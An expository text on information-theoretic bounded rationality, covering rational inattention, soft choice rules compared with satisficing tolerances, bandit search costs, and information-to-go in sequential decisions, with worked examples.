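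Matějka and McKay model attention with an agent that doesn't know the options' payoffs. Before choosing, it can ask any questions about them, but asking carries a utility penalty proportional to the expected reduction in entropy. It then takes the option that looks best given the answers. They prove that the best strategy never has two different answers that lead to the same action, since the agent would be penalized for a distinction it doesn't use. The penalty is then proportional to the mutual information between states and actions, and the choice probabilities follow the soft rule with the learned default.

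The agent in this model always takes the option it considers best, given what it has learned. Its choices look random to an outside observer because it has chosen to learn only a limited amount, and the information it gets is noisy. If the options all look alike beforehand, the default is uniform and the result is the multinomial logit, a standard economic model of choices among separate options such as products or means of transport. The choice probabilities then depend only on the actual payoffs and the price of information, not on what the agent believed at the start.

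Economists already had two justifications for the logit. One adds random noise to each option's utility, but the noise must follow the extreme value distribution, and Matějka and McKay find no clear economic or psychological reason why it should. The other is an axiom that Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, under which the ratio between the probabilities of two options doesn't depend on what else is available. Costly attention provides a third justification, but it is only as convincing as the case for Shannon's measure of the cost. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that other information costs lead to other choice models.

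### Duplicates and dropped options

Luce's axiom has an awkward consequence, which the economist Gerard Debreu pointed out in 1960. Suppose a traveler is indifferent between a bus and a train and takes each half the time. If the bus company adds a second bus that differs only in color, a plain softmax gives each of the three options a probability of one third, so the train's share falls from one half to one third.

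With a learned default, the train keeps its half, and the two buses share the other half in any proportion. Matějka and McKay prove that this holds for any options that the agent knows to be duplicates, even if it doesn't know what they pay. A softmax counts labels, whereas mutual information depends on what the agent has to find out, and a second bus adds nothing to that. (A fixed default could give the same answer, but only if someone set it to one half, one quarter and one quarter beforehand.)

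Adding an option can even make an existing one more likely to be chosen, which is impossible in a softmax. Matějka and McKay give an example with two states, one more likely than the other. One action yields 1 in the less likely state and nothing in the other, and a safe action always yields one half. The agent takes the safe action without checking the state. Then a third action is added, which yields a large gain in the likely state and an equal loss in the unlikely one. Checking the state is now worthwhile, and if the agent finds that it is in the unlikely one, it may as well take the action that yields 1, which it never took before.

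The medium coat vanished because the learned default can fall to zero. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2016), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice*, give the exact condition. Every action must satisfy

$$\sum_s p(s)\,\frac{e^{\beta U(s,a)}}{Z(s)}\le 1,$$

with equality if the agent ever takes it. The left-hand side is the factor by which each round of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm multiplies the action's average probability. For the medium coat the factor settles at 0.79, so its share keeps shrinking. The soft-rule equation alone isn't enough to identify the best policy, because always taking the same action satisfies it whatever that action is.

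In one of their examples, exactly one of ten products is good, worth 1, and the others are worth nothing. The first product has a 22% chance of being the good one, and each later product is 0.8 times as likely as the one before. At an information price of 1 per nat, the buyer considers only the first three and picks them 54%, 32% and 14% of the time. Whichever of the three the buyer picks, it is the good one about 31% of the time. The fourth product has an 11.5% chance of being good, just below the 11.6% cutoff. The buyer never picks any of the last seven products, even though there is a 45% chance that one of them is the good one. At lower prices, the buyer considers more products.

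The set of options in use doesn't always grow as information becomes easier to get. Another of their examples has a safe option worth 5.5 and five risky ones, each equally likely to be worth 10 or nothing.

| Price per nat | Options the agent uses |
|---|---|
| 30 | Safe only |
| 20 | Safe and risky |
| 2 | Risky only |
| 1 | Safe and risky |

When the price of information is high, the agent chooses the safe option to avoid investigating. When the price is very low, the agent chooses it in the rare case (1 in 32) when all five risky options are worthless. At prices in between, the agent learns enough to find a promising risky option but not enough to recognize that rare case. An observer who sees only which options an agent uses therefore can't tell from the safe option's presence whether the agent is well informed or hardly informed.

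### States that share an action

With a learned default, the soft rule also treats two states identically if each action has the same utility in both, however different the states look. *Rationally Inattentive Behavior* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2017) shows that this property distinguishes Shannon's cost from others in a broad family of cost functions, but also cites experiments in which people treat such states differently.

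Genewein and colleagues show that the agent may also group states whose best actions differ. Their example is a shop's recommender system, which suggests another item based on what a customer has bought. Each of 13 purchases has one ideal match worth 3 units, such as a sleeve for a laptop or cream for strawberries. The best-seller in the same category, such as computers or fruit, is worth 2.2, and the best-seller in the wider department is worth 1.6.

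With β at 1.3, the system recommends the category best-seller for all but three of the purchases. It responds to grapes, strawberries and limes the same way, so it doesn't need to tell them apart. As β rises from zero, the system moves in sharp steps from one response for everything, through several levels of grouping, to a separate match for each item. Between steps, it uses the same set of recommendations and only becomes more consistent about when to use each.

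The groups come entirely from the utilities. No input specified that grapes resemble limes, and if the two had called for recommendations with nothing in common, there would have been no reason to group them.

The same paper applies this to perception, with a simulated animal that hunts small and medium-sized prey and flees from large predators. Its senses and its choice of action each have their own penalty for using information. When both penalties are low, the animal's senses use about 2 bits, mainly to tell apart the kinds of small prey, which call for different hunting methods, and to tell medium-sized prey from large predators. They don't distinguish one large predator from another, because the right response is always to flee, or separate the medium-sized prey by size, which would gain nothing. When only the penalty on the choice of action rises, the animal can no longer use different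 hunting methods reliably, and its best senses distinguish only predators from prey. A sensor that Genewein and colleagues designed to report size as accurately as possible does equally well here, at about 3 units of utility, but uses more information. They found the two-stage solutions by repeating the equations until the numbers settled. Unlike the one-stage algorithm, this method has no proof that it reaches the best solution.

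## What does a tolerance save, and do soft rules keep within one?

Suppose the quiz contestant doesn't mind losing up to 100 units. If the contestant knows that the prizes differ by 100 or less, the left door is good enough, so no clue is needed. If they differ by more, the contestant has to pick the better door, and finding it takes one full bit. The information needed still jumps from 0 to 1 bit, but at a gap of 100 instead of zero.

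In general, a tolerance rule accepts any action in the set

$$A_\varepsilon(s)=\{a : U(s,a)\ \ge\ \max_{a'}U(s,a')-\varepsilon\}$$

The condition applies to each state separately, so a small change in ε can have a large effect. For the traveler in the earlier example, the right coat is worth 10 and the medium coat is worth 6 in any weather. With ε at 4, the medium coat is always acceptable and the traveler needs no forecast. With ε at 3.9, the medium coat is never acceptable, and matching the coat to the weather takes 1 bit. If the traveler only had to keep the *average* loss to 3.9, about 0.01 bits would be enough, because using the forecast occasionally would lower the average from 4 to 3.9.

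### Good enough

The idea of a tolerance goes back to Simon's house seller, who takes any offer above a set price. Simon named this behavior *satisficing* in 1956. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of the research since then, describes it as a search in which the agent examines options one at a time, takes the first that reaches an aspiration level, and lowers that level if no option reaches it within a fixed time.

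An aspiration level is a fixed amount, while a tolerance is relative to the best option. A seller can tell whether an offer is above $15,000 by looking at that offer alone, but can't tell whether it is within $1,000 of the best offer without knowing the best offer. If the agent knows what the best option is worth but not which option it is, it can set its aspiration level at the best utility minus ε, and the two rules coincide.

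Simon expected the objection that $25,000 is better than $16,000 even if both are satisfactory. He replied that offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller never gets to choose between the two, and that money above a certain amount may add little utility. He also compared satisficing to checking whether a production plan stays within the available labor and steel, which is simpler than finding the best plan.

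### Infinitely many options

In *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy consider K slot machines, each of which always pays the same amount, so a single try reveals what it pays. The amounts are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Every machine is equally likely to be the best, so identifying the best one takes log₂ K bits, or about 10 for 1,000 machines and 20 for a million. After trying t machines, an agent has found the best one with probability at most t/K.

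Now suppose the agent tries the machines in numerical order and settles for the first that pays within ε of the best. When K is very large, the best machine pays almost exactly 1, so each machine is acceptable with probability ε. The agent needs 1/ε tries on average, and each try answers a yes-or-no question whose entropy is

$$h(\varepsilon)=-\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon-(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

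Finding the first acceptable machine therefore takes h(ε)/ε bits, however many machines there are.

| Tolerance, ε | Bits to identify the first acceptable machine | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 8.1 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 11.4 | 1,000 |
| 0 | unlimited | unlimited |

Halving a small tolerance adds only about one bit but doubles the number of tries.

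The order of inspection matters because a tolerance only divides the machines into acceptable and unacceptable ones. For 1,000 machines at a tolerance of 0.1, working out the whole division would take about 469 bits, compared with 10 bits to identify the best machine. A tolerance saves bits when the search stops at the first acceptable machine. With a fixed order, that machine usually has a low number, so a few bits are enough to name it.

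If the agent instead tries machines in random order, it could end up with any of them, so naming its choice again takes log₂ K bits. Most of those bits come from the agent's own randomness rather than the payoffs. When 100 of 1,000 machines are acceptable and the agent picks one of them at random, the mutual information between the payoffs and the choice is log₂(1/ε), or 3.3 bits, which is even less than the 4.7 bits for a fixed order. Russo and Van Roy make the same distinction with a different randomized choice, which has high entropy but depends little on the unknown payoffs.

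Ortega and colleagues point out that a fixed order is also vulnerable in practice, because an opponent who knows it can put all the acceptable options at the end. With 100 acceptable machines out of 1,000, the agent would then need 901 tries, whereas a random order would take about 10 on average whatever the opponent did.

To predict which satisfactory option someone will choose, a theory must specify the order in which they encounter the options. Simon noted that offers for a house come in a definite sequence, so "take the first satisfactory one" gives a precise prediction. A chess player who finds a forced mate usually plays it without looking for another, but Simon had no theory of which mate the player would find first.

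The search can be shorter when options share features. Russo and Van Roy describe a website with an endless supply of advertisements. Each has d yes-or-no features, such as whether it shows a celebrity, and its revenue depends on those features plus an effect of its own. The site could look for the first advertisement that has the best combination of features and whose own effect is within ε of the highest possible. Identifying that advertisement takes at most d + h(ε)/ε bits, which is less than 15 for ten features and a tolerance of 0.1.

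### How far a soft rule falls short

A soft rule has no set of acceptable actions, since it gives some probability to every action in its default. Braun and Ortega (2014), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality and ε-Optimality*, asked whether it stays close to the best anyway. They proved that its expected loss is limited by the default probability of the best action, a\*:

$$U(a^*)-\sum_a\pi(a)\,U(a)\ \le\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{1}{q(a^*)}$$

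The proof compares the soft rule with always taking the best action:

1. Always taking a\* gives a utility of U(a\*) and a penalty of (1/β) ln(1/q(a\*)) for departing from the default.
2. The soft rule maximizes utility minus penalty, so its score is at least U(a\*) − (1/β) ln(1/q(a\*)).
3. The soft rule's own penalty can't be negative, so its expected utility is at least as high as its score.

With K options and a uniform default, the average loss is at most (ln K)/β. For 1,000 options, ln K is 6.9, so a β of about 138 or more guarantees an average loss of at most 0.05. Doubling the number of options raises that threshold by only about 14. The bound doesn't depend on the gaps between options, so it holds even when a very close runner-up makes the best option hard to find.

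The bound is higher than the actual average loss, even in the worst case. At a β of 138, the average loss is largest when the other 999 options all have utilities about 0.039 below the best, and it is then 0.032. If the utilities are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, the average loss is about 0.007.

With infinitely many options and a uniform default, the bound is useless, because ln K has no limit. The same proof works, though, if the comparison is with a tolerance rule that draws from the default until it finds an acceptable action. This gives

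$$\text{expected loss}\ \le\ \varepsilon+\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{1}{q(A_\varepsilon)}$$

for any ε, where q(A_ε) is the default probability of drawing an acceptable action. In the slot machine problem, 1% of the machines are within 0.01 of the best, so a β of about 115 keeps the average loss to 0.05 however many machines there are.

Braun and Ortega also give a sharper bound for utilities that are all at least one unit apart, as they are when utility is simply a rank. With a uniform default, the probability of missing the best option is then at most e^(−β), so the expected loss is at most

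$$e^{-\beta}\,(U_{\max}-U_{\min})$$

For 1,000 ranks, this guarantees an average loss of at most 0.05 at a β of about 9.9, compared with 138 under the general bound. When the ranks are exactly one unit apart, a β of about 3 is enough. The improvement depends entirely on the gaps. If the smallest gap were a hundredth of a unit, β would have to be 100 times as large to give the same probability of finding the best option.

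### An average is not a guarantee

These bounds limit only the average loss, so they don't support the remark Braun and Ortega make after each one, that once β is high enough, any decision is within ε of the optimum. Suppose 999 of 1,000 options trail the best by 0.06, just outside a tolerance of 0.05. At a β of 138, the average loss is only 0.012, but the soft rule still picks an option outside the tolerance about 20% of the time. The remark fails even more plainly for ranks, because every choice except the best loses at least one whole unit.

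There is a correct statement about single decisions. All the options that lose more than ε have a combined weight of at most e^(β(U(a\*) − ε)) in the soft rule, while the best option alone has a weight of q(a\*)e^(βU(a\*)). Therefore

$$\Pr(\text{loss}>\varepsilon)\ \le\ \frac{e^{-\beta\varepsilon}}{q(a^*)}$$

With 1,000 options and a tolerance of 0.05, β must be about 230 to keep the chance of a loss above the tolerance below 1%, and about 414 to keep it below one in a million. So a soft rule can make unacceptable choices very rare without an enormous increase in β, but no finite β rules them out.

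### Choosing against an opponent

Choosing at random among unequal options can only lower expected utility when nobody interferes, but it can help against an opponent. In the first of two such games that Braun and Ortega analyze, the agent commits to a probability for each option, and the opponent then removes any options it likes, as long as at least one is left. The agent draws from the remaining options, with their probabilities scaled up to sum to 1.

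An agent that put all its probability on the best option would have nothing left if the opponent removed that option. A tolerance rule has the same problem if the opponent removes every acceptable option. The soft rule still works, because removing options doesn't change the ratios between the probabilities of the others, so the result is exactly the soft rule for the smaller set. With 1,000 options, a uniform default and a β of 138, the agent therefore stays within 0.05, on average, of the best remaining option, whatever the opponent removes. The constant ratios that help here gave the wrong answer when the bus company added a second bus.

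In the second game, the opponent sets new utilities between 0 and 1 in each round and may base them on the agent's current probabilities. After each round, the agent learns all the utilities and applies the soft rule, using its latest probabilities as the default for the next round. Braun and Ortega show that this is a known method of hedging bets. With 1,000 options and 10,000 rounds, a β of 0.037 keeps the agent within 0.04 per round of the best single option in hindsight. β can be this low because the agent's preferences build up over many rounds.

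Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, prove that using a soft rule with no real opponent is equivalent to playing against an imaginary one. The agent chooses its probabilities, and the adversary then subtracts an amount from the value of each action, incurring a penalty that grows exponentially with that amount. The adversary does best by choosing amounts that leave all the actions equally good. For the commuter, it would add 20 minutes more to the motorway than to the main road, exactly canceling the motorway's advantage. The result explains why an agent using a soft rule spreads its choices as if it expected an opponent. It doesn't show that the rule is the best defense against a real opponent, who may have quite different options.

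### Deliberation as a series of draws

The commuter draws roads from habit until accepting one, a procedure statisticians call rejection sampling. This makes the soft rule closely resemble satisficing, because the agent examines options in random order and stops at the first it accepts. Ortega and colleagues even call T, the target utility in the acceptance probability e^(β(U(a) − T)), an aspiration level. However, the agent's standard for acceptance is partly random.

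The average number of draws is

$$\frac{e^{\beta T}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_a q(a)\,e^{\beta U(a)}$$

Braun and Ortega state that this number grows exponentially with β. Their formula gives exponential growth only if the target is higher than the best available utility. If the target equals the best utility, the agent always accepts the best option when drawn, so the average number of draws cannot exceed 1/q(a\*). The commuter draws the motorway 10% of the time, so the limit is 10 draws.

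| β, per minute saved | Draws with a target of 20 minutes | Draws with a target of 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 11 |
| 1 | 10 | 220,000 |

The motorway saves 20 minutes, and no road saves 30. A commuter who insists on saving 30 minutes and is almost strictly rational (high β) will reject even the motorway nearly every time. An unrealistic target does little harm when β is low but a lot when β is high.

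If the target T is below the best utility, the agent accepts every option above T with certainty, and the procedure no longer gives the exact soft rule. Raising β then makes the agent stricter about options below T, but it still doesn't distinguish among those above. As β goes to infinity, rejection sampling therefore becomes the tolerance rule, which is Simon's satisficing with T as the aspiration level.

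In the slot machine problem with a target of 1, the average number of draws is about β, so it grows in proportion to β rather than exponentially. Ortega and colleagues found roughly the same relationship in their simulated search over a million options.

The agent can make its draws all at once. As Ortega and colleagues explain, an agent can judge whether an option is good enough by examining that option alone, whereas calling it the best requires comparing it with all the others. If one machine in ten is acceptable, an agent that can examine 44 machines at once has a 99% chance of finding at least one acceptable machine.

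### Which rule is cheaper?

For a fixed default, each rule uses the least information for a different requirement. If the agent must limit its average loss, the soft rule uses the least, because it has the highest score and any policy with the same expected utility and a smaller relative entropy would score higher. If every loss must stay within ε, the policy that uses the least information is the default restricted to the acceptable actions, with their relative probabilities unchanged. It uses log₂(1/q(A_ε)) bits, and any other way of choosing among acceptable actions departs further from the default.

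With a very large number of slot machines, three rules that all lose 0.05 on average compare as follows:

| Rule | Bits | Average number of tries | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First acceptable machine in a fixed order, ε = 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Random acceptable machine, ε = 0.1 | 3.3 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Soft rule by rejection sampling, β = 20 | 2.9 | 20 | almost 1 |

The soft rule uses the fewest bits, but loses more than 0.1 on about 14% of its choices. Reducing that share to 1% would require a β of 46, which takes 4.1 bits and 46 tries. At that setting, it uses more information than the random tolerance rule, which never loses more than 0.1.

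*Satisficing* targets that someone sets by hand have no guarantee of being efficient in this sense, as *Deciding What to Learn* (2021) notes. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same criticism of ε-optimal actions, which trade information against loss but not necessarily in the best way. The table shows the size of the problem in one case: "first within 0.1" takes 1.8 bits more than the minimum for its average loss. (Some learning algorithms avoid this by calculating their own targets.)

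The soft rule uses fewer bits than either tolerance rule but takes twice as many tries. For rejection sampling with the target at the best utility, the natural logarithm of the average number of tries equals the relative entropy in nats plus β times the average loss. The second term is 1 nat here, which multiplies the number of tries by about 2.7. The extra tries come from acceptable machines that the soft rule happens to reject, and from bad ones, which it rejects many times before occasionally accepting one.

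When each try uses up resources, a definite threshold limits average loss better than a soft rule. Artinger and colleagues report that studies of optimal search commonly conclude that an agent should keep looking until an option exceeds a fixed level. The case for the soft rule depends on counting bits of information, and is weak where the main burden is examining options one by one.

Another advantage of a soft rule is that its behavior changes gradually as utilities change. Under a tolerance rule, a tiny change in an option's utility can take it from acceptable to forbidden, so small errors in estimating utilities can change the choice completely. *Optimal Approximation* (Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues, 2020) studies how much of this sensitivity is unavoidable. If we measure the change in choice probabilities by relative entropy, no rule with the same limit on average loss can be smoother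 than the exponential rule by more than a constant factor.

They also prove that no rule that is smooth in this sense can keep every single loss within a tolerance. An option's probability has to fall to zero once it trails the best option by more than the tolerance, and the relative entropy from a distribution that includes the option to one that excludes it is infinite. This problem doesn't arise when the change is measured by ordinary differences in probability. For that case, Epasto and colleagues construct a rule that reduces an option's probability linearly as it falls behind. The rule changes gradually, like a soft rule, and never loses more than its tolerance. With two doors and a tolerance of 100, the contestant would open the better door 50% of the time at a gap of zero, 75% at a gap of 50, and always at a gap of 100 or more.

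### Setting the tolerance

An agent that knows what a search costs can work out the best tolerance. Ortega and Braun give the general principle, which is to stop when the expected gain from searching further equals its cost. For the slot machines, an agent with a machine that falls ε short of 1 has an ε chance of finding something better on the next try, and would gain ε/2 on average if it did. The expected gain is ε²/2, so if each try costs c, the best tolerance is

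$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{2c}$$

If each try lowers the agent's payoff by 0.005, the agent should accept anything within 0.1 of the maximum. If that loss is 100 times smaller, the tolerance falls only to 0.01.

Impatience has a similar effect. Russo and Van Roy give each round slightly less weight than the one before, so early losses matter most. If the weight falls by 1% per round, a tolerance of 0.1 keeps the total weighted loss to at most 10. Thompson sampling, which searches for the best machine, loses 50. With unlimited machines it never plays the same one twice, because there is always likely to be a better one it hasn't tried. If the weight falls by only 0.01% per round, the best tolerance is about 0.01, which keeps the loss to at most 100, while Thompson sampling loses 5,000. Thompson sampling compares worse when later rounds count for more, because it never stops searching.

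Simon worked out the equivalent for the house seller, whose lowest acceptable price on any day is what they can expect to get by waiting. Suppose one offer arrives per day, equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and the house must be sold by the fourth day. On the last day the seller takes whatever is offered, which is $15,000 on average. The lowest acceptable price is therefore $15,000 on the third day, $16,250 on the second and about $16,950 on the first.

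Simon doubted that people do this, because it takes nearly complete knowledge of future offers, much more than the seller needs once the price is set. A more realistic seller would start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust. Simon suggested that aspiration levels generally rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. The falling level ensures that the agent eventually finds something acceptable. The agent can also respond to failure by looking for options it hadn't considered.

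Used-car dealers behave much like this. Artinger and colleagues describe a study of online car sales in which virtually all dealers started high and cut the price at fixed intervals, usually by a set amount, until the car sold. Dealers in densely populated areas with more competitors waited less between cuts. With this rule, the same dealer could offer two nearly identical cars at different prices only because one had been for sale longer.

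For a soft rule, β follows directly from what a nat of information is worth, if the agent knows that. Otherwise a designer can choose an acceptable average loss ε and set β to (ln K)/ε, which is more than high enough to keep the average loss within ε. Braun and Ortega see this link as an improvement on tolerance models, where the choice of ε is usually arbitrary. But someone still has to decide how much loss is acceptable or what a nat of information is worth.

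Both ε and β also depend on the units of utility. When the scale is unknown, it may be easier to set a tolerance as a percentage. Epasto and colleagues do this by applying the exponential rule to the logarithm of each utility, which makes an option's probability proportional to its utility raised to the power β. For 1,000 options with positive utilities, a power of 138 guarantees an average of at least 95% of the best utility, whether the amounts are in cents or millions.

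## What changes when one decision leads to the next?

The game ends once the quiz contestant opens a door, but for most agents, each action also changes the situation in which they choose next. Polani and colleagues studied this problem in 2006 with a model of a cell colony, loosely based on slime molds and algae that can reproduce only when they have enough cells.

The colony needs 100 cells to reproduce. At each step it splits its cells into a group that tries to grow and a group that simply persists. The growing cells either all double, with probability 0.4, or all die, with probability 0.6. A fixed share of the persisting cells always dies, which is half in the main example. Suppose a colony of 80 puts 40 cells into growth. If growth succeeds, those 40 become 80, 20 of the others survive, and the colony reaches 100. If growth fails, only the 20 surviving persisters are left.

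The 80-cell colony's chance of reproducing, p, depends on the chance at 20 cells. A colony of 20 can return to 80 by risking everything twice, which succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Therefore p = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.16 × p, which gives p of about 0.44. The chance at 20 is 0.16 × p, or about 0.07.

The *Bellman equation* does the same calculation for every state at once:

$$V^\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a|s)\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s')+V^\pi(s')\big]$$

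Here V is the value of being in state s and following policy π from then on, p(s'|s,a) is the probability that action a leads to state s', and r is the immediate reward (1 for reaching 100 cells, otherwise 0). The inner sum is the utility of an action, which now includes everything that follows from it. Problems of this form, where the next state depends only on the current state and action, are called Markov decision processes.

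The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm finds the best soft rule for a single choice, where the utilities are fixed. In a sequence of decisions, the utilities depend on the policy. If the agent chooses less carefully, later states become less valuable, which changes which actions are worth taking now. Polani and colleagues therefore calculate the utilities under the current policy, find the best soft policy for those utilities, and repeat both steps until the results stop changing. This happened in every example they tried, though they had no proof that it must.

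### What the colony needs to know

The colony's state is its size, and the model treats all sizes below 100 as equally likely. Policy complexity then measures how closely the number of cells at risk has to follow colony size.

| Persisting cells lost per step | Policy | Average chance of reproducing | Bits per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Optimal | 0.40 | 3.70 |
| 10% | Optimal | 0.35 | 5.36 |
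| 50% | Optimal | 0.28 | 4.84 |
| 50% | Soft (β = 100) | 0.27 | 1.73 |
| 50% | Nearly ignores size | 0.20 | Almost 0 |

When half the persisting cells die at each step, giving up 0.01 of the chance of reproducing reduces the information needed by 64%. Giving up less than 30% of that chance removes the need for nearly all the information.

The model's arithmetic suggests why. A colony of 80 has to risk 40 cells to finish in one step, while a colony of 95 has to risk only 35, so the required number drops by one for about every three cells the colony gains. But a colony of 80 that risks 42 cells still reaches 100 if growth succeeds, and has 19 survivors instead of 20 if it fails. This lowers its chance of reproducing by less than a thousandth. Strict optimality still requires the exact number, which repeats the problem of the nearly equal doors at each colony size. Risking one cell too few is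 much worse. A colony of 80 that risks 39 ends up just short of 100 even when growth succeeds, and its chance of reproducing falls from 0.44 to about 0.24. A rule that saves information should therefore err on the side of risking too many cells.

In the last row, any colony of 50 or more that risks exactly 50 cells reaches the threshold if growth succeeds. This gives half of all sizes a 0.4 chance, so the average is 0.20 even if every smaller colony fails.

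Polani and colleagues got these results from a model, not from measurements of living colonies. The number of bits also depends on how the model describes an action. A colony that always risks every cell it has succeeds about 25% of the time on average, not far below the optimum. This policy uses about 6.6 bits if an action is a *number* of cells, because the action differs at every colony size, but it uses none if an action is a *proportion* of the colony, because the action is always the same. Cells that always try to divide would follow this policy without any information about the colony's size. The optimal policy therefore requires 4.84 bits for a colony that counts out its cells, but a colony organized differently might need far fewer.

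### Information over a whole route

The colony's figure in bits is an average over single decisions. Tishby and Polani wanted to measure the information in all of an agent's future actions. They compare a maze to a code. If we replace every junction with a roundabout, the driver makes only yes-or-no choices (leave here or keep going round), and a route becomes a string of binary digits. The smallest number of choices needed to get from one place to another measures how complex the journey is.

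To extend this to uncertain outcomes and endless tasks, Tishby and Polani define the *information-to-go*. This is the relative entropy between the agent's actual future, as a sequence of states and actions, and a default future in which every state and action is drawn independently of the ones before. Each step from state s and action a to the next state s' and next action a' adds two terms:

$$\log_2\frac{p(s'|s,a)}{\hat p(s')}\;+\;\log_2\frac{\pi(a'|s')}{\hat\pi(a')}$$

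The hats mark the defaults. Tishby and Polani use a uniform distribution as the default for states and the policy's average over those states as the default for actions.

The first term, the environment's response, measures how much the agent's action narrows down where it will be next. In a maze of 64 cells where every move succeeds, it is log₂ 64, or 6 bits, at each step. The second term, the agent's decision, adds 1 bit per move if the policy goes up in half the cells and right in the other half, and 0 bits if it goes right everywhere.

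Because the terms add up step by step, information-to-go follows a recursion just like the Bellman equation: it equals the expected information in the next step plus the information-to-go from there. Combining the two recursions gives a soft rule for whole courses of action,

$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{\hat\pi(a)\,e^{\beta U(s,a)-\mathcal I(s,a)}}{Z(s)},$$

where 𝓘 is the information-to-go in nats. The new part is the 𝓘 in the exponent. An action that leads to a more demanding future becomes less probable, exactly as if it had a lower utility.

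Tishby and Polani tried this on a small maze, with the start in the lower left corner and the target in the upper right. The agent loses one point per step until it reaches the target. When β is small, the agent wanders almost at random, so it uses little information to make decisions but takes a long time to arrive. As β rises, its choices become less random and its routes get shorter. In the limit of very large β, the agent takes a shortest route, and if there are several, it picks the one that needs the least information. Standard planning algorithms have no preference among equally short routes. As with the colony, the calculation converged, but there was no proof that it always will.

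It is less clear that an agent should care about the total. Suppose part of the floor is wet, and a move there carries the agent to either of two cells with equal probability. The environment's term drops from 6 bits to 5. Minimizing information-to-go therefore slightly favors the wet cells, all else being equal, even though the agent's decisions are no easier there. Tishby and Polani defend the total as a way to find the policy that commits the agent least to a particular future, and they planned to calculate the agent's part separately. That separate figure seems the right measure of what a decision requires of the agent.

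### Attention now or attention later

A walker who takes care to find the marked path at the edge of a forest can follow it for the next hour without thinking about directions. Van Dijk and Polani (2011), in *Look-Ahead Relevant Information*, measured this kind of saving in a simulated pond crossing.

The pond is 40 cells across. The agent moves one column east with each jump and chooses only whether to veer north, veer south or go straight. It loses one point per jump, or ten if it lands in water. A dry path runs along the northern side, two strips of lily pads cross the middle, and a second dry path in the south ends in water. Lily pads are unstable, so half the jumps from them land one cell too far north or south.

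Each strip of lily pads is three cells wide. The only safe jump is straight ahead from a middle cell and away from the water from an edge cell, so the agent has to know where it is before every jump. On the dry path, several actions are safe in each cell, so the agent can mostly ignore its position. The northern dry path and the lily pads give the same score, and minimizing the information in each decision separately gives the agent no reason to prefer either.

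van Dijk and Polani's *look-ahead information* includes the later decisions:

$$I^\pi(s)=H(A)-H(A|s)+E\big[I^\pi(s')\big]$$

The agent's part of information-to-go is the information the agent uses in the present state plus what it can expect to use from the next state on. It leaves out the environment's part. When the agent's choices take this total into account, the agent takes the northern dry path whenever it can reach it. The best policy then uses 0.78 bits per jump instead of about 1.04, which is 25% less, with no loss of points. The agent uses more information than before in the first five jumps, because it has to steer toward the right path.

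The advantage shrinks to about 10% as the required score drops, then disappears, and at the lowest values of β the look-ahead agent does slightly worse than the other one. Van Dijk and Polani suspect this happens because the search sometimes stops at a local optimum, or because their measure is an imperfect guide to the true total. They also point out that their figures leave out the effort of predicting future information needs. An agent that can tolerate a mediocre crossing may do just as well without looking ahead.

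The same experiments exposed a flaw in the method behind the colony figures, which treats every state as equally likely whatever the agent does. An agent that avoids water will seldom be in it. The method gave 0.86 bits for the best crossing, but the policy uses 1.07 bits in the states the agent actually visits. When little information was available, allowing the agent more bits even led the method to policies that scored worse. Those scores can't be the best possible, since an agent can always ignore extra information. Van Dijk and Polani fixed most of this by updating the distribution of states along with the policy.

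The saving in the colony model holds despite the flaw. If all sizes are equally likely, the soft policy achieves 0.27 with 1.73 bits, so a better search could only reduce the bits further. But a colony that starts from a single cell will spend more time at small sizes than this assumes, and the information it needs over its lifetime could be quite different.

### Losses that add up

A tolerance that is harmless in a single decision can lead to a large loss over a long sequence. Suppose an agent always takes an action whose utility is within ε of the best, where utility includes everything that would follow if the agent acted optimally afterwards. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, the agent's total loss can be as much as ε + 0.99ε + 0.99²ε + … = 100ε.

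With a tolerance of 0.1 per decision, the agent could lose 10 units overall. To keep the total loss within 0.1, it would need a tolerance of 0.001. If every decision were like the slot machine problem, where choosing a random acceptable machine takes log₂(1/ε) bits, the stricter tolerance would add 6.6 bits per decision. The bound on soft rules grows in the same way. With four actions and a uniform default, a β of 1.4 is enough to keep the average loss in a single decision within 1 unit, but keeping the total within 1 unit may take a β of up to 139.

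A policy can meet a single tolerance ε for the total loss, measured from the start, and still fall more than ε short of optimal later, as Leike (2016) notes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. Exact optimality doesn't have this weakness, because a policy that is optimal at the start also takes optimal actions in every situation it can lead to.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to planning when the transition probabilities are themselves uncertain, gives an example of how bad this can get. The agent plays optimally for a fixed number of steps and then repeats one arbitrary action forever. If the agent can earn up to 1 unit per step, again with a 1% discount, the best possible total is 100, and everything after step 459 is worth less than 1 unit when measured from the start. A policy that plays perfectly until then and earns nothing afterwards is therefore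 within 1 unit of optimal at the start, but measured from step 460 it loses up to 100 units.

This policy also uses no information after step 459. An agent that minimizes the total information it uses, and only has to satisfy a tolerance set at the start, has a strong incentive to adopt it.

Even without discounting, an agent can also act badly in rare situations and stay within a tolerance on average loss. If a warehouse robot meets a fire on one run in 1,000, it can lose 10 units each time and still have an average loss of only 0.01. Leike rules this out by defining an ε-optimal policy as one that is within ε of the best after every possible history, however unlikely. The drawback is that the agent must be able to distinguish situations it will almost never see.

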